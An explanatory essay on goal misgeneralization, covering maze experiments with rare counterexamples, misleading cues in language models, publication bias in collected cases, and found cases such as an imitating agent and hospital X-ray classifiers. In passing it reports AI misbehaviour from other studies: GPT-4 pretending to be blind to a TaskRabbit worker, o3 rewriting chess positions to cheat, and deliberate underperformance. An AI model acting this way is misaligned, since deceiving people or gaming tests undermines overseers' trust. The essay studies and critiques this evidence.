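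An agent may see thousands of counterexamples, all correctly rewarded, and still learn the wrong goal. The reported training settings imply that each agent in the corner game trained on roughly 1.6 million mazes. When 1 percent of the mazes had the cheese somewhere other than the corner, an agent saw around 16,000 of them, which was still too few to teach it the right goal.

Longer training helped a little. When 0.1 percent of levels in the dish game separated the goal from the cue, agents that had misgeneralized after 200 million steps gradually stopped doing so as training continued. Longer training helped less when these levels were even rarer, and 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the paper's alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

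The threshold also depends on how noticeable the cue is. The agents in the dish game received each maze as a stack of grids, with one grid showing the position of the cheese and six identical grids showing the position of the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to bias the agents toward the cue. With only one dish grid, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the failure when separating levels were a small share of the total, and adding grids made it much more susceptible. The 1 percent in the table therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to display the dish, and is not a constant of machine learning.

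The change from failure to success was also uneven within a single agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout and moved the cheese through 122 positions. As the share of separating levels in training rose, agents found the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents still failed in certain positions. An average score over test levels would hide these failures, and a developer who tried only a few positions could easily miss them.

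### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives rare exceptions more weight. Training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret across levels rather than maximize its average score. Regret is the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing such levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

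In theory this works completely. A policy that can see the whole level could be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has expected regret of at most ε under every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. With the earlier tolerance of 0.02, the deployment loss would be at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.45.

Real adversaries are less thorough. One method in the experiments stored levels with high regret and replayed them, and another also edited stored levels to make similar ones. When 1 percent of levels were separating levels, all versions of both methods avoided the failure in the corner game, but ordinary training did not. The strongest version edited levels and had access to the best achievable score in each. It was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of separating levels tested, down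 to one in 100,000.

However, knowing the best achievable score is a demanding requirement. For Keys and Chests, the researchers' program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level. When the same editing method instead used an estimate of that score based on the agent's past results, it did worse in this game than ordinary training. The estimates were misleading because high scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests.

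An adversary also needs a way to reach separating levels. The standard editing method could copy the ones it had found but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so it could not produce any when training contained none. A version that could move the cheese freely succeeded even then. In all of these experiments, the developer could also give a correct reward in any level the adversary chose. Correct rewards are easy to give when the goal is to reach a piece of cheese, but much harder when a person has to judge an unusual request.

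Training agents to maximize their worst-case score failed because the lowest scores come from unsolvable levels. In the corner game, these made up about 80 percent of the adversary's stored levels for most training mixtures. The agents learned little from them and performed badly even in ordinary levels.

### Misleading cues in language models

Language models can also learn misleading cues, including about which tool to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They gave it 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 math problems, for which code is useful. In some training runs, they attached an irrelevant piece of text, such as a tag resembling a web index number, to every factual question and to none of the math problems, so the correlation was perfect.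 They then tested the model on new math problems with the same text attached.

With the web index tag, the model searched the web on 40.1 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. On harder problems, the tag raised the rate from 2.7 to 22.6 percent. The tag had little effect on a model trained without any cue.

The behavior only partly matches goal misgeneralization. The reward depended solely on the final answer, so a pointless search did not reduce the model's reward as long as the answer was still right. Arguably, the designers never rewarded restraint. When the researchers added a penalty for each search or calculation that a second language model judged unnecessary, the effect of the cue almost disappeared.

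*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared more models and varied the strength of the correlation, though only between two levels. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on nine artificial datasets in which 10 or 90 percent of the examples had a misleading pattern. In one dataset, correct answers about a document tended to include a date, whether or not the question called for one. The team used three training methods, for a total of 162 trained models.

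Accuracy often, but not always, fell when the share of misleading examples rose from 10 to 90 percent. It dropped sharply when the preferred response to questions about a document was almost always "no answer". When the correct answers to math problems almost always lay between 1 and 5, models trained on preferences between pairs of answers lost a little accuracy, while some trained to imitate correct answers improved. Shuieh and colleagues tested only two shares, so they could not locate a threshold. They also measured accuracy rather than how often models followed the cue, so a fall could mean that a model had adopted the misleading pattern or that it had become worse at the task.

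A system may not follow the cue even when the correlation is perfect. In the always-A experiment by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, the larger models kept doing the math, although choosing A would have earned them full reward. How many exceptions a model needs to avoid following the cue probably depends a good deal on what it could already do before training.

### Which of several valid cues a system learns

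When training contains no exceptions, several goals may fit equally well, and something other than the reward must determine which one the system learns. Langosco and colleagues expected systems to favor goals that are easier to learn, either because they rely on simpler features or because they are achieved more often. Keys, for instance, are a more frequent target than opened chests. This is plausible, but nobody can use it to predict a particular case without knowing which features are simple for the network to learn.

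Brown and Young tried to make such predictions. Their 108 agents each learned to reach a colored shape in a maze. Twelve trained on a single goal each, one for every combination of three colors and four shapes. The other 96 started as copies of these twelve and then trained on a second goal, which could be red or black. An agent earned one point for reaching the goal and lost a tenth of a point for every other step, so when the goal was a red cross, the reward did not distinguish "go to the cross" from "go to the red thing".

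The 276 test pairings included a color and two shapes that no agent had trained on. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An agent with erratic or circular preferences would not fit this formula. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the preferred object in the remaining quarter with an average accuracy of 89.73 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The average also includes 190 other agents trained with distracting objects, and it excludes pairings in which the agent was nearly indifferent.

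Shape usually influenced the agents more than color did, but this depended on the particular shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses more than for red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond went for red objects more than for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young capture this with a model that gives each feature a strength and each pair of features a degree of similarity. In simplified form, an agent's training raises the value of a feature in proportion to its strength plus its similarity to the other feature of the goal. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Red has a similarity of −0.4 to crosses and 0.4 to diamonds. After training on a red cross, the values of the two features are therefore in the proportion

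cross : red = (8.9 − 0.4) : (4.5 − 0.4) = 8.5 : 4.1,

so about two thirds of the goal's value belongs to its shape. For a red diamond the proportion is

diamond : red = (3.5 + 0.4) : (4.5 + 0.4) = 3.9 : 4.9,

and color comes out ahead. The model gets the direction right in both cases, although the real agent's preference for red over diamonds was stronger than this suggests. It also makes the yellow gem less puzzling. Color can win against a weak shape and lose to a strong one, so Langosco's 89 percent need not conflict with a general tendency to follow shape.

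An agent's earlier training also mattered. Features that appeared only in the first goal kept much of their value after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the agent barely learned the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than one trained only on the red cross, because going to red things already worked.

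The full model uses 57 fitted numbers to predict all 298 agents' choices from their training histories. It correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88 percent of clear-cut pairings. A version given only the last goal was right in 77 percent, so the earlier goal clearly mattered. A version given both goals but not their order was right in 87 percent. Order explained little of the overall variation, though it could change an agent's preferences considerably in particular cases, especially when the goals shared a feature.

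These numbers come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per agent. The prominence of shape could well be specific to image-processing networks. For language models, the experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a cue's meaning matters. A code-like header attached to every factual question was as reliable a cue for searching as the web index tag, but it raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with up to 39.2 for cues that seemed related to searching.

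Competence seems to matter too. When the researchers attached cues to the math problems instead, the model did not learn to run code whenever it saw them. It had also made little progress on those problems, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45 to 75 percent. A system can hardly learn a misleading reason to use a tool before it can use the tool at all. This fits the worry that goal misgeneralization accompanies capability, though two kinds of task are weak evidence for a general rule.

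### Rare exceptions in ordinary training data

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the correlation is imperfect. In two of the three maze games, the failure persisted when one training level in a hundred contradicted the cue. The standard demonstrations, which use perfect correlations, may therefore still be relevant to ordinary data, which contains exceptions. But the maze games give little reason for concern about a cue that fails in a third of the training examples, at least if the exceptions resemble the situations the system will meet later.

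The overall training score barely helps a developer detect that a system is following the cue. If 1 percent of the examples are exceptions, following the cue lowers the score by at most one point in a hundred, and such a small shortfall could have many other causes. Scoring the exceptions separately would reveal the problem, but only if the developer has thought of the cue. The regret-based methods don't require this, but so far they have worked mainly in small mazes where a program can generate new levels and compute or estimate the best possible score.

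Adding exceptions is the obvious remedy, and it worked in CoinRun, Monster Gridworld and all three of the newer maze games. The share of exceptions needed ranged from 2 percent or less to around 10 percent in the games, and it changed with something as minor as how many times the input showed a dish. A developer therefore has to find the right share for a new system by testing. The exceptions also have to be varied. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined them to the area around the corner in their own maze, ordinary training did badly at every size of area they tested.

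The timing of exceptions may matter too. Brown and Young's agents tended to keep relying on a feature that had worked in an earlier stage of training if it still worked in the next. Modern language models are also trained in stages, so if they behave the same way, exceptions that appear only in the last stage may have to overcome an established preference. None of these studies tested this directly by giving otherwise identical systems the same exceptions either early or late in training.

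## What gets published and what does not

Researchers choose which setups to try, adjust or drop, and readers repeat some published cases of goal misgeneralization far more than others. Systems in ordinary use may also misgeneralize without anyone noticing, or without anyone outside the company that runs them hearing about it. Some of these selection effects make the failure look cleaner or more common than it is, and others make it look rarer.

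### How much coaxing the examples took

After Shah and colleagues published their examples, a reader asked how hard they had been to find and whether they had taken much "coaxing". One of the team answered from memory, warning that some details were probably wrong. In this account, the two found cases, the partner-following agent and InstructGPT, had needed no coaxing. The three constructed cases had very different histories.

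The Monster Gridworld team set out to produce an agent that needs shields in short episodes and keeps collecting them in long ones, which took quite a bit of adjustment. At one stage the agent ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. At another it seemed to wander almost at random, possibly because the apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little. The researchers probably solved this by using fewer objects or a larger board.

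Tree Gridworld was originally the same kind of game, adapted for an agent that never stops learning. The team could not find a training algorithm that worked, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. After quite a while, the researchers realized they could show a similar problem without the shields. The agent started to learn in this simpler game, and the rest took only a little tuning.

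The arithmetic dialogues were easier. The team reasoned that a system whose task requires gathering information might come to treat this as valuable for its own sake. The prompt based on this idea worked immediately.

The team also tried many ideas that never became good enough for the paper. In one, the researchers guessed that a language model summarizing news articles might learn that stating facts about the world is important, and might then make some up when summarizing an essay that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but it behaved oddly in general rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal, and the researchers took the idea no further.

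For most of this history, the researchers were struggling to train a competent agent, which does not show that goal misgeneralization is rare or that they had to force it. An agent that cannot plan a route, or never learns to collect anything, gives no evidence about which goal a capable agent would have learned. The faster monsters are more troubling, because the researchers used them to deliberately strengthen the cue. Running away was a good way to avoid the penalty, and they removed that option so that collecting shields would be worthwhile.

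A capable system that pursues the intended goal despite having a tempting cue available would be real evidence against goal misgeneralization being common. The researcher described no setbacks of this kind, but discussed only a few of the abandoned attempts.

Even a complete log of attempts would not give a base rate. If a team tried twenty setups and five produced the failure, the 25 percent would mainly measure how good the team was at designing setups to produce it. This is why Shah and colleagues caution that deliberately designed examples provide little evidence of how likely the failure is.

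The same researcher did offer an opinion on frequency. A reader suggested that systems can misgeneralize competently in weird circumstances but don't do so by default in most situations. The researcher agreed about the systems of 2022, because they were not particularly general or competent, but expected that to change as systems improved. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the researcher had spent a long time trying to produce the failure.

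### Filters that favor clean and vivid cases

The news-summary idea failed because observers could not attribute a goal to the model, and Shah's definition requires this as one of its three conditions. The condition is sensible, since without it almost any mistake in a new situation would count. But it also excludes muddled failures. A model might follow a misleading cue part of the time, do the intended task part of the time and otherwise produce nonsense. This case would not qualify, even if the cue caused most of the harm.

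This filter may matter most for language models. The same team member said that in unusual situations these models still look competent in some respects, but behave so strangely that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them. If language models usually fail this way, the published cases are much tidier than the typical one.

Some readers doubted that even the published cases were clear examples of goal misgeneralization. One objected that all three constructed examples looked like capability failures, arguing that the shield-collecting agent had no opportunity to adapt to a sudden change, the tree-chopping agent eventually learned from its mistake, and Gopher was just matching patterns badly. The first two points seem weak, because an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal may also fail to adapt, or may recover later. The third is harder to dismiss, because the only evidence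 that Gopher had a goal of asking questions is that it asked one when it didn't need to.

The videos used to illustrate these cases are also selected. On the website for their paper, Shah and colleagues show videos of the CoinRun and Monster Gridworld agents, label them "cherry-picked", and link to randomly selected ones. They do the same for agents that learned the intended goal. The main-page videos of the partner-following agent were chosen at random. Readers can therefore check how typical a clip is on the website, but not if they come across it alone elsewhere.

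People who collect cases also filter them. When Shah and colleagues announced their public spreadsheet, they addressed anyone who had "come across goal misgeneralisation in AI research". This wording favors researchers over people who run into a strange failure while using a product. The team separately welcomed work on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

Publicity seems to be one reason these collections grow. An older list of specification gaming examples, compiled in much the same way, had 30 entries when it went online in April 2018, and DeepMind (2020) put the total at around 60 two years later. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the list, its compiler reports a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention".

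Many of the behaviors are much older than the list. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list, includes a program described in 1983 that won a fleet-design competition two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Three entries come from one 1994 paper on virtual creatures that learned tricks such as growing tall and falling over to gain speed. At least eleven entries reached the list through one 2018 collection of surprises in digital evolution. The length of the list therefore depends on who heard about the list, which earlier collections the compiler knew, and whether three tricks in one paper count as one case or three.

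DeepMind wrote that such behaviors "are common" and cited around 60 examples in the same sentence. They may well be common, but 60 examples gathered over several decades would be equally consistent with their being rare. The list's entry rule also resembles the requirement of an attributable goal. According to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the category is for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

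Vivid cases spread further than dull ones. When Langosco and colleagues first presented CoinRun and their other games, they hoped the examples would draw attention to goal misgeneralization, the way a well-known boat race example had for specification gaming. In that example, an agent circles endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. A reader advised them to make clips of five to ten seconds, because the boat race clip had been so funny and easy to share. The compiler of the specification gaming list thought the list was popular partly because it is fun to read about AI systems that cheat in unexpected ways.

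An agent that runs past a coin makes a much better video clip than an assistant that books slightly worse flights, although the assistant's failure may be closer to what most users would encounter. Repetition can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is, since a hundred papers that cite CoinRun are all citing the same case.

Copying cases from one source to another can introduce errors. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead. It credits the case to a 2018 bug report. The copied list credits it to a 2017 paper, and cites a 2018 bug report for a different case, in which a robotic arm moved a table instead of the block on it. Somebody apparently mixed up the two. The error is harmless here, but a wrong source makes it harder to look up what the system was rewarded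 for, and the classification depends on that.

The collections also lack negative results. Some have been published, such as those for the longer training episodes in Monster Gridworld and for the larger Qwen models in the always-A experiment. But these appear as contrasts in papers about the failure, so they come from settings that researchers chose because they expected something to go wrong. A team that trained a system for some ordinary purpose and found that it ignored every misleading cue would have little reason to publish the result.

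### Filters that hide real cases

Other filters work in the opposite direction and keep failures out of the record. In an experiment, researchers can see from a falling reward that something is wrong. In ordinary use, people often have no reward to watch, and the system's competence makes the problem harder to spot. Alice might pay for expensive night flights for months and assume that nothing better was available. Many failures would also be mild, like collecting surplus keys in Keys and Chests, and people report small, steady losses less readily than disasters and absurdities.

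Someone who does notice a problem may still be unable to classify it. Shah and Krakovna use two criteria to classify a problem as goal misgeneralization. The training data must have been correct, and the system must be acting competently toward a goal.

An outsider can often answer the second question by watching the system, but answering the first requires knowledge of the training data, which companies rarely publish in full. The workbook's quiz appropriately includes the answer "It depends (not enough information)". One of the quiz's four examples is InstructGPT giving detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbor's house.

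Access to the developers may not be enough either, as the InstructGPT case shows. Shah's team asked them how the human raters would have scored such harmful answers. The developers guessed that some raters would have scored them high and others low. Shah's team expected such questions to become harder as systems grow more complicated, because there will be more feedback to analyze and it will be harder to work out how raters would have responded to answers they never saw. People who tried to classify the strange behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had even less information, because they did not know how the model had been trained or rewarded.

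Companies may also leave cases unreported. A developer that finds during testing that its model relies on a misleading cue can add counterexamples, retrain the model and release it without disclosing the problem. The developer has little to gain from disclosing it, and nobody outside these companies knows how often this happens.

Developers face some pressure to disclose faults. One researcher who has worked on several studies of misbehaving language models says one goal of adversarial testing is to ensure that a model's published documentation covers every known violation of its intended behavior that users might have to deal with, except perhaps obvious and well-known ones. Even perfect documentation of this kind would cover only the faults that remain at release. It would omit any cue that the developer found and removed beforehand, even though that cue would be good evidence of how often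 training produces the failure.

Personal contact can determine whether a discovered case gets published. Shah and colleagues learned about the partner-following agent from a colleague, and it presumably helped that a team at the same company had trained it. A similar agent at a company with no interest in goal misgeneralization might have been recorded only as a curiosity in someone's notes.

Finally, people report some failures under other names. Langosco and colleagues first called their results, including the CoinRun experiment, failures of "objective robustness", and the name "goal misgeneralization" came later. Researchers had also reported misleading cues in image classifiers under other names before Shah and colleagues discussed them as possible goal misgeneralization. Databases of AI incidents contain many failures from real use, but their entries are hard to match to particular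 mechanisms.

The specification gaming list contains at least one entry that may be goal misgeneralization instead. Neural networks meant to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones relied on the two kinds appearing in alternating order and learned nothing about the pictures. If the labels were correct, the networks were rewarded for the right thing but followed a cue that coincided with it, much like the language models for which the correct option was always A. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the networks did once the order changed, and on whether a classifier can be said to have goals. Because the entry is listed as specification gaming, someone searching for cases of goal misgeneralization would not find it.

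### How the same number of cases can hide different rates

We can write the chance that a trained system becomes a documented case as a product of five factors:

P(documented) = C × L × S × N × P

- C is the share of systems whose training contains a cue that is correlated with the intended goal.
- L is the share of those systems that learn to follow the cue.
- S is the share of those that meet a separating situation in use and fail there.
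- N is the share of those failures that somebody notices.
- P is the share of the noticed failures that somebody identifies as goal misgeneralization and publishes.

Each factor after the first applies only to the systems that remain after the previous step, so the steps need not be independent. The product of the first three, C × L × S, is the true rate of failure in use, and the last two factors depend on observers.

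Suppose that developers have put 10,000 systems into use. The table follows them through two imaginary worlds, with invented numbers.

| Step | World 1: share | World 1: systems left | World 2: share | World 2: systems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correlated cue exists (C) | 80% | 8,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| The system learns it (L) | 50% | 4,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Use separates cue from goal (S) | 50% | 2,000 | 5% | 25 |
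| Someone notices (N) | 5% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Someone identifies and publishes it (P) | 10% | **10** | 50% | **10** |

Both worlds end up with ten published cases. The true rates, however, are

World 1: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent

World 2: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent.

Suppose two worlds each have the same ten published cases, but the failure is 80 times as common in the first as in the second. A person who had only those cases could not tell which world they lived in.

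The ten cases are also better evidence about the form of the failure in World 2 than in World 1. In World 2 they make up 40 percent of all failures, so they probably resemble the rest. In World 1 they make up half a percent, and if people there mostly notice and publish the funny or dramatic cases, the other 1,990 could look quite different.

A rise in the number of published cases is ambiguous for the same reason. If a publicity campaign in World 2 persuaded people to publish every failure they noticed, the number of published cases would double to 20 even if no more failures occurred. Naming the phenomenon in 2022 probably had some effect of this kind, because people can hardly identify a failure as goal misgeneralization before they have heard the term.

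Constructed cases bypass most of the chain. The researchers make sure that a cue exists and that a test separates it from the goal, and they watch the test, which in effect sets C, S and N to 100 percent. Their results bear mainly on L, the chance that a system learns the cue, and only for the cue and type of system they chose. Adjusting the setup to make the cue more attractive, as with the faster monsters, raises L too. So dozens more demonstrations could leave us just as uncertain about the rate in use.

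A random sample would be far more useful than a longer list. If investigators picked 100 of the 10,000 systems at random and tested each one in situations where its cues no longer matched its goal, they would expect to find about 40 cue-following systems in World 1 and about 5 in World 2. To do this, they would need access to the systems and some idea of which cues to test.

### Anecdotes and existence proofs

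In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) raise related complaints about research on scheming, which they define as an AI system "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published this, funders withdrew from the field.

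Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in a famous story about GPT-4. In the story, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so readers cannot check what other hints the model received.

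Their second complaint is that many studies lack a proper comparison. These studies in effect compare a model with perfect behavior, but some lapses will occur by chance. Even when researchers report a rate, it depends on what they count. One study found that the model o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74 percent of its chess games against a strong opponent, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

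Other studies include a comparison that doesn't settle the question. In research on deliberate underperformance, models gave more wrong answers when researchers told them to, which might only show that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues propose testing alarming results by repeating the experiment with a harmless cover story. A model given conflicting instructions about shutting down might waver no more than one told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

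These criticisms apply only partly to goal misgeneralization, which Summerfield and colleagues mention in passing. They list it among phenomena involving a "mis-specified goal", although by definition its specification is correct, so even specialists evidently blur the labels. The standard demonstrations mostly consist of repeated trials with reported rates, and many have good controls, such as the permeable wall in CoinRun. The complaint about anecdotes applies more to the found cases, especially InstructGPT, where the classification depends on a guess about raters.

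The researcher mentioned earlier, who had helped to write several of the papers under criticism, agreed with much of this but defended the use of single cases as existence proofs. The reply distinguishes three purposes:

- To find out how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, controls are essential, because researchers can produce almost any tendency by asking for it.
- To find out whether a model is capable of something, a single demonstration may be enough if the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident.
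- To refute a claim that a model always behaves as intended, one counterexample is enough, and controls matter less.

The third point is simple logic, and it applies to the original purpose of CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues wanted to convince other machine learning researchers that goal misgeneralization existed, and by their account nobody had yet demonstrated it experimentally.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this defense and give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. We can't tell from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so we would have to see whether it happens repeatedly. This is a fair warning about single transcripts from a language model, whose outputs vary from one attempt to the next. It is less of a problem for CoinRun, because agents in two laboratories, trained with different algorithms, repeatedly ran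 past the coin. A single case can serve as an existence proof, but only if it is repeatable enough to rule out an accident.

The dispute is partly about how readers use such proofs. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of deception that explicitly offers its single example as an existence proof and draws no conclusion about likelihood. They welcome caveats like this but point out that caveats don't stop others from citing the work as stronger evidence than it is. The reply correctly objects that researchers can't always predict or control how the public will react, but this doesn't make the resulting impression more accurate.

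Some people would accept weaker evidence because the possible consequences are so serious. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because they think it encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. Both sides can be partly right, since how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it are separate questions. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe may justify expensive precautions, but its severity is not evidence that the chance is higher.

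They advise researchers to report how often a behavior occurred and in what circumstances, and to consider preregistration, which means publishing the plan before running the experiment. A team studying goal misgeneralization could announce its cues, its training setups and the number of agents it will train, then publish every outcome, including those where agents pursued the intended goal. This would reveal the coaxing and the negative results. It would not help with closed training data or with companies that do not publish their results, because outside researchers cannot preregister the training of systems they do not control.

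## Cases found in systems built for other purposes

In some of the standard demonstrations, researchers adjusted the training to produce the failure. This cannot have happened when a failure was found in a system built for another purpose. Researchers still had a lot of influence over these cases, because they usually chose the situation that exposed the failure and sometimes also chose the mix of training data.

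### An agent that copied the wrong route

The clearest case found in a system built for another purpose is the agent that followed its partner between colored spheres. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team designed it to learn a route by watching someone else, and described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022).

The agent earns a point for the first sphere it enters and for each later sphere that comes next in a hidden order. It loses a point for each wrong sphere. With five spheres, an order picked at random is right one time in twelve. During training, a bot that knows the order appears and disappears, so the agent has to watch it and then remember the route. The reward depends on which spheres the agent enters, not on whether it stays near the bot.

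However, the designers made following likely in other ways. They gave the agent a second training objective, which was to predict where the bot was, because agents without it ignored the bot and scored nothing. They also kept the agent from outgrowing the bot. In a small, flat world with four spheres, agents first learned to follow, then to remember the route, and eventually to work out the order by trial and error without any help. To prevent this last step, the designers made the worlds harder as the agent improved. They tracked how much it gained from the bot with the measure

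CT = ½ × (F − S) / E + ½ × (H − S) / E,

where E is the bot's score, and F, H and S are the agent's scores when the bot is present for the full episode, for the first half, and not at all. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. One that also remembers the route scores 1, and one that does equally well alone scores 0. The worlds became harder when the measure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, so the agent went on depending on the bot. The designers did this for convenience, since learning from others was what they wanted to study.

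The designers found the failure because they wanted to prove that the agent was copying the bot. Each task had two equally good routes, one the reverse of the other, and in 1,000 trials the agent always completed the one the bot had shown. The designers then had the bot visit the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept repeating the wrong route after the bot had disappeared.

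This was good evidence of copying, but the designers also recognized it as a safety problem, which they called "objective misgeneralisation". They found it unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. Edward Hughes, one of the designers, alerted Shah's team to the case. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), repeats the result and the explanation. It proposes training with more varied experts, including some with different aims, so that the agent learns whom to copy.

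The designers had plotted single episodes. Shah and colleagues tested the agent with 100 random seeds for each of three partners: an expert, a bot that acted at random, and the anti-expert, which always went to a wrong sphere next. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far worse than a random policy, because an agent that follows the anti-expert through eleven spheres gains one point and loses ten, and it loses more if it moves faster.

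Researchers designed this misleading partner, first to check for copying and then to measure the damage. A partner that is always wrong is an extreme case. The agent could still learn and recall the correct route when the researchers added up to 30 percent random noise to the bot's movements, although it had never trained with a noisy bot. A clumsy partner would probably do much less harm than a misleading one.

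It is also uncertain whether a little tuning would enable the agent to do the intended task in the new setting, as Shah's definition requires. An agent with a misleading partner has to find the order by itself, and in the designers' example this agent could not solve the task without a bot. Agents did become independent in the simple world, which suggests that more training might be enough, but it is unknown how much the harder worlds would require.

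### Hospitals, rulers and snow

In some medical imaging cases, the misleading correlation came from everyday practice. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital, and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2 percent were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana.

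The researchers trained one classifier on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They measured performance by the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | New images from the same source | NIH only | Mount Sinai only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
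| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both sources scored 0.931 overall, but within either hospital system it did about as well as the classifier trained on that system alone. Much of its apparent advantage came from telling the two sources apart. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, scored 0.861.

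The size of that score follows from the numbers of images. In the pooled data, 91.5 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1 percent of the images without it did. The rule is right when the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it has to guess when both are from the same place. The expected score is therefore

0.915 × 0.799 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.857,

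which is close to the result on the test images.

A separate network trained to recognize the source of an image was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

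To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. The classifier relied more on the hospital an image came from when the hospital better predicted pneumonia. When the pneumonia rate was 5 percent at both, the classifier scored 0.739 on new images from the two sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two sources and 0.641 on Indiana.

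This experiment supports the explanation, but it also uses a correlation that the researchers strengthened on purpose. The natural data give a milder picture. The classifier trained on both sources had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so relying on the hospital did not visibly make it worse there than its rivals. The main harm was that its score of 0.931 would have given doctors elsewhere too much confidence in it. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so all its scores are rough.)

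The hospitals' images were also labeled differently. An automatic system labeled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. NIH and Indiana used stricter labels. A classifier that called Mount Sinai images positive more readily was therefore partly predicting, correctly, the results of a looser labeling rule. This makes the case harder to classify as goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback, because the standard for a correct label differed somewhat between hospitals.

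Zech's team also trained these classifiers specifically to test whether such systems work at other hospitals. The case counts as found mainly because the team reproduced an existing design for detecting pneumonia and the difference in rates was already in the data. The team did choose to pool the two collections, but that is an ordinary choice for anyone who wants more data.

The skin-lesion system that responded to rulers was a less contrived case, because its developers noticed the problem while trying to detect malignant lesions. Doctors presumably measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers would be more common in pictures of malignant ones. Another team found a similar problem with other markings in skin images.

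The wolf-and-husky classifier does not belong with these two, because its builders planted the snow that it learned to detect.

### Whether a classifier can have a goal

Shah and colleagues define a goal purely in terms of behavior, so they can interpret all three classifiers as possible cases of goal misgeneralization, with the learned goals "detect hospital", "detect rulers" and "detect snow".

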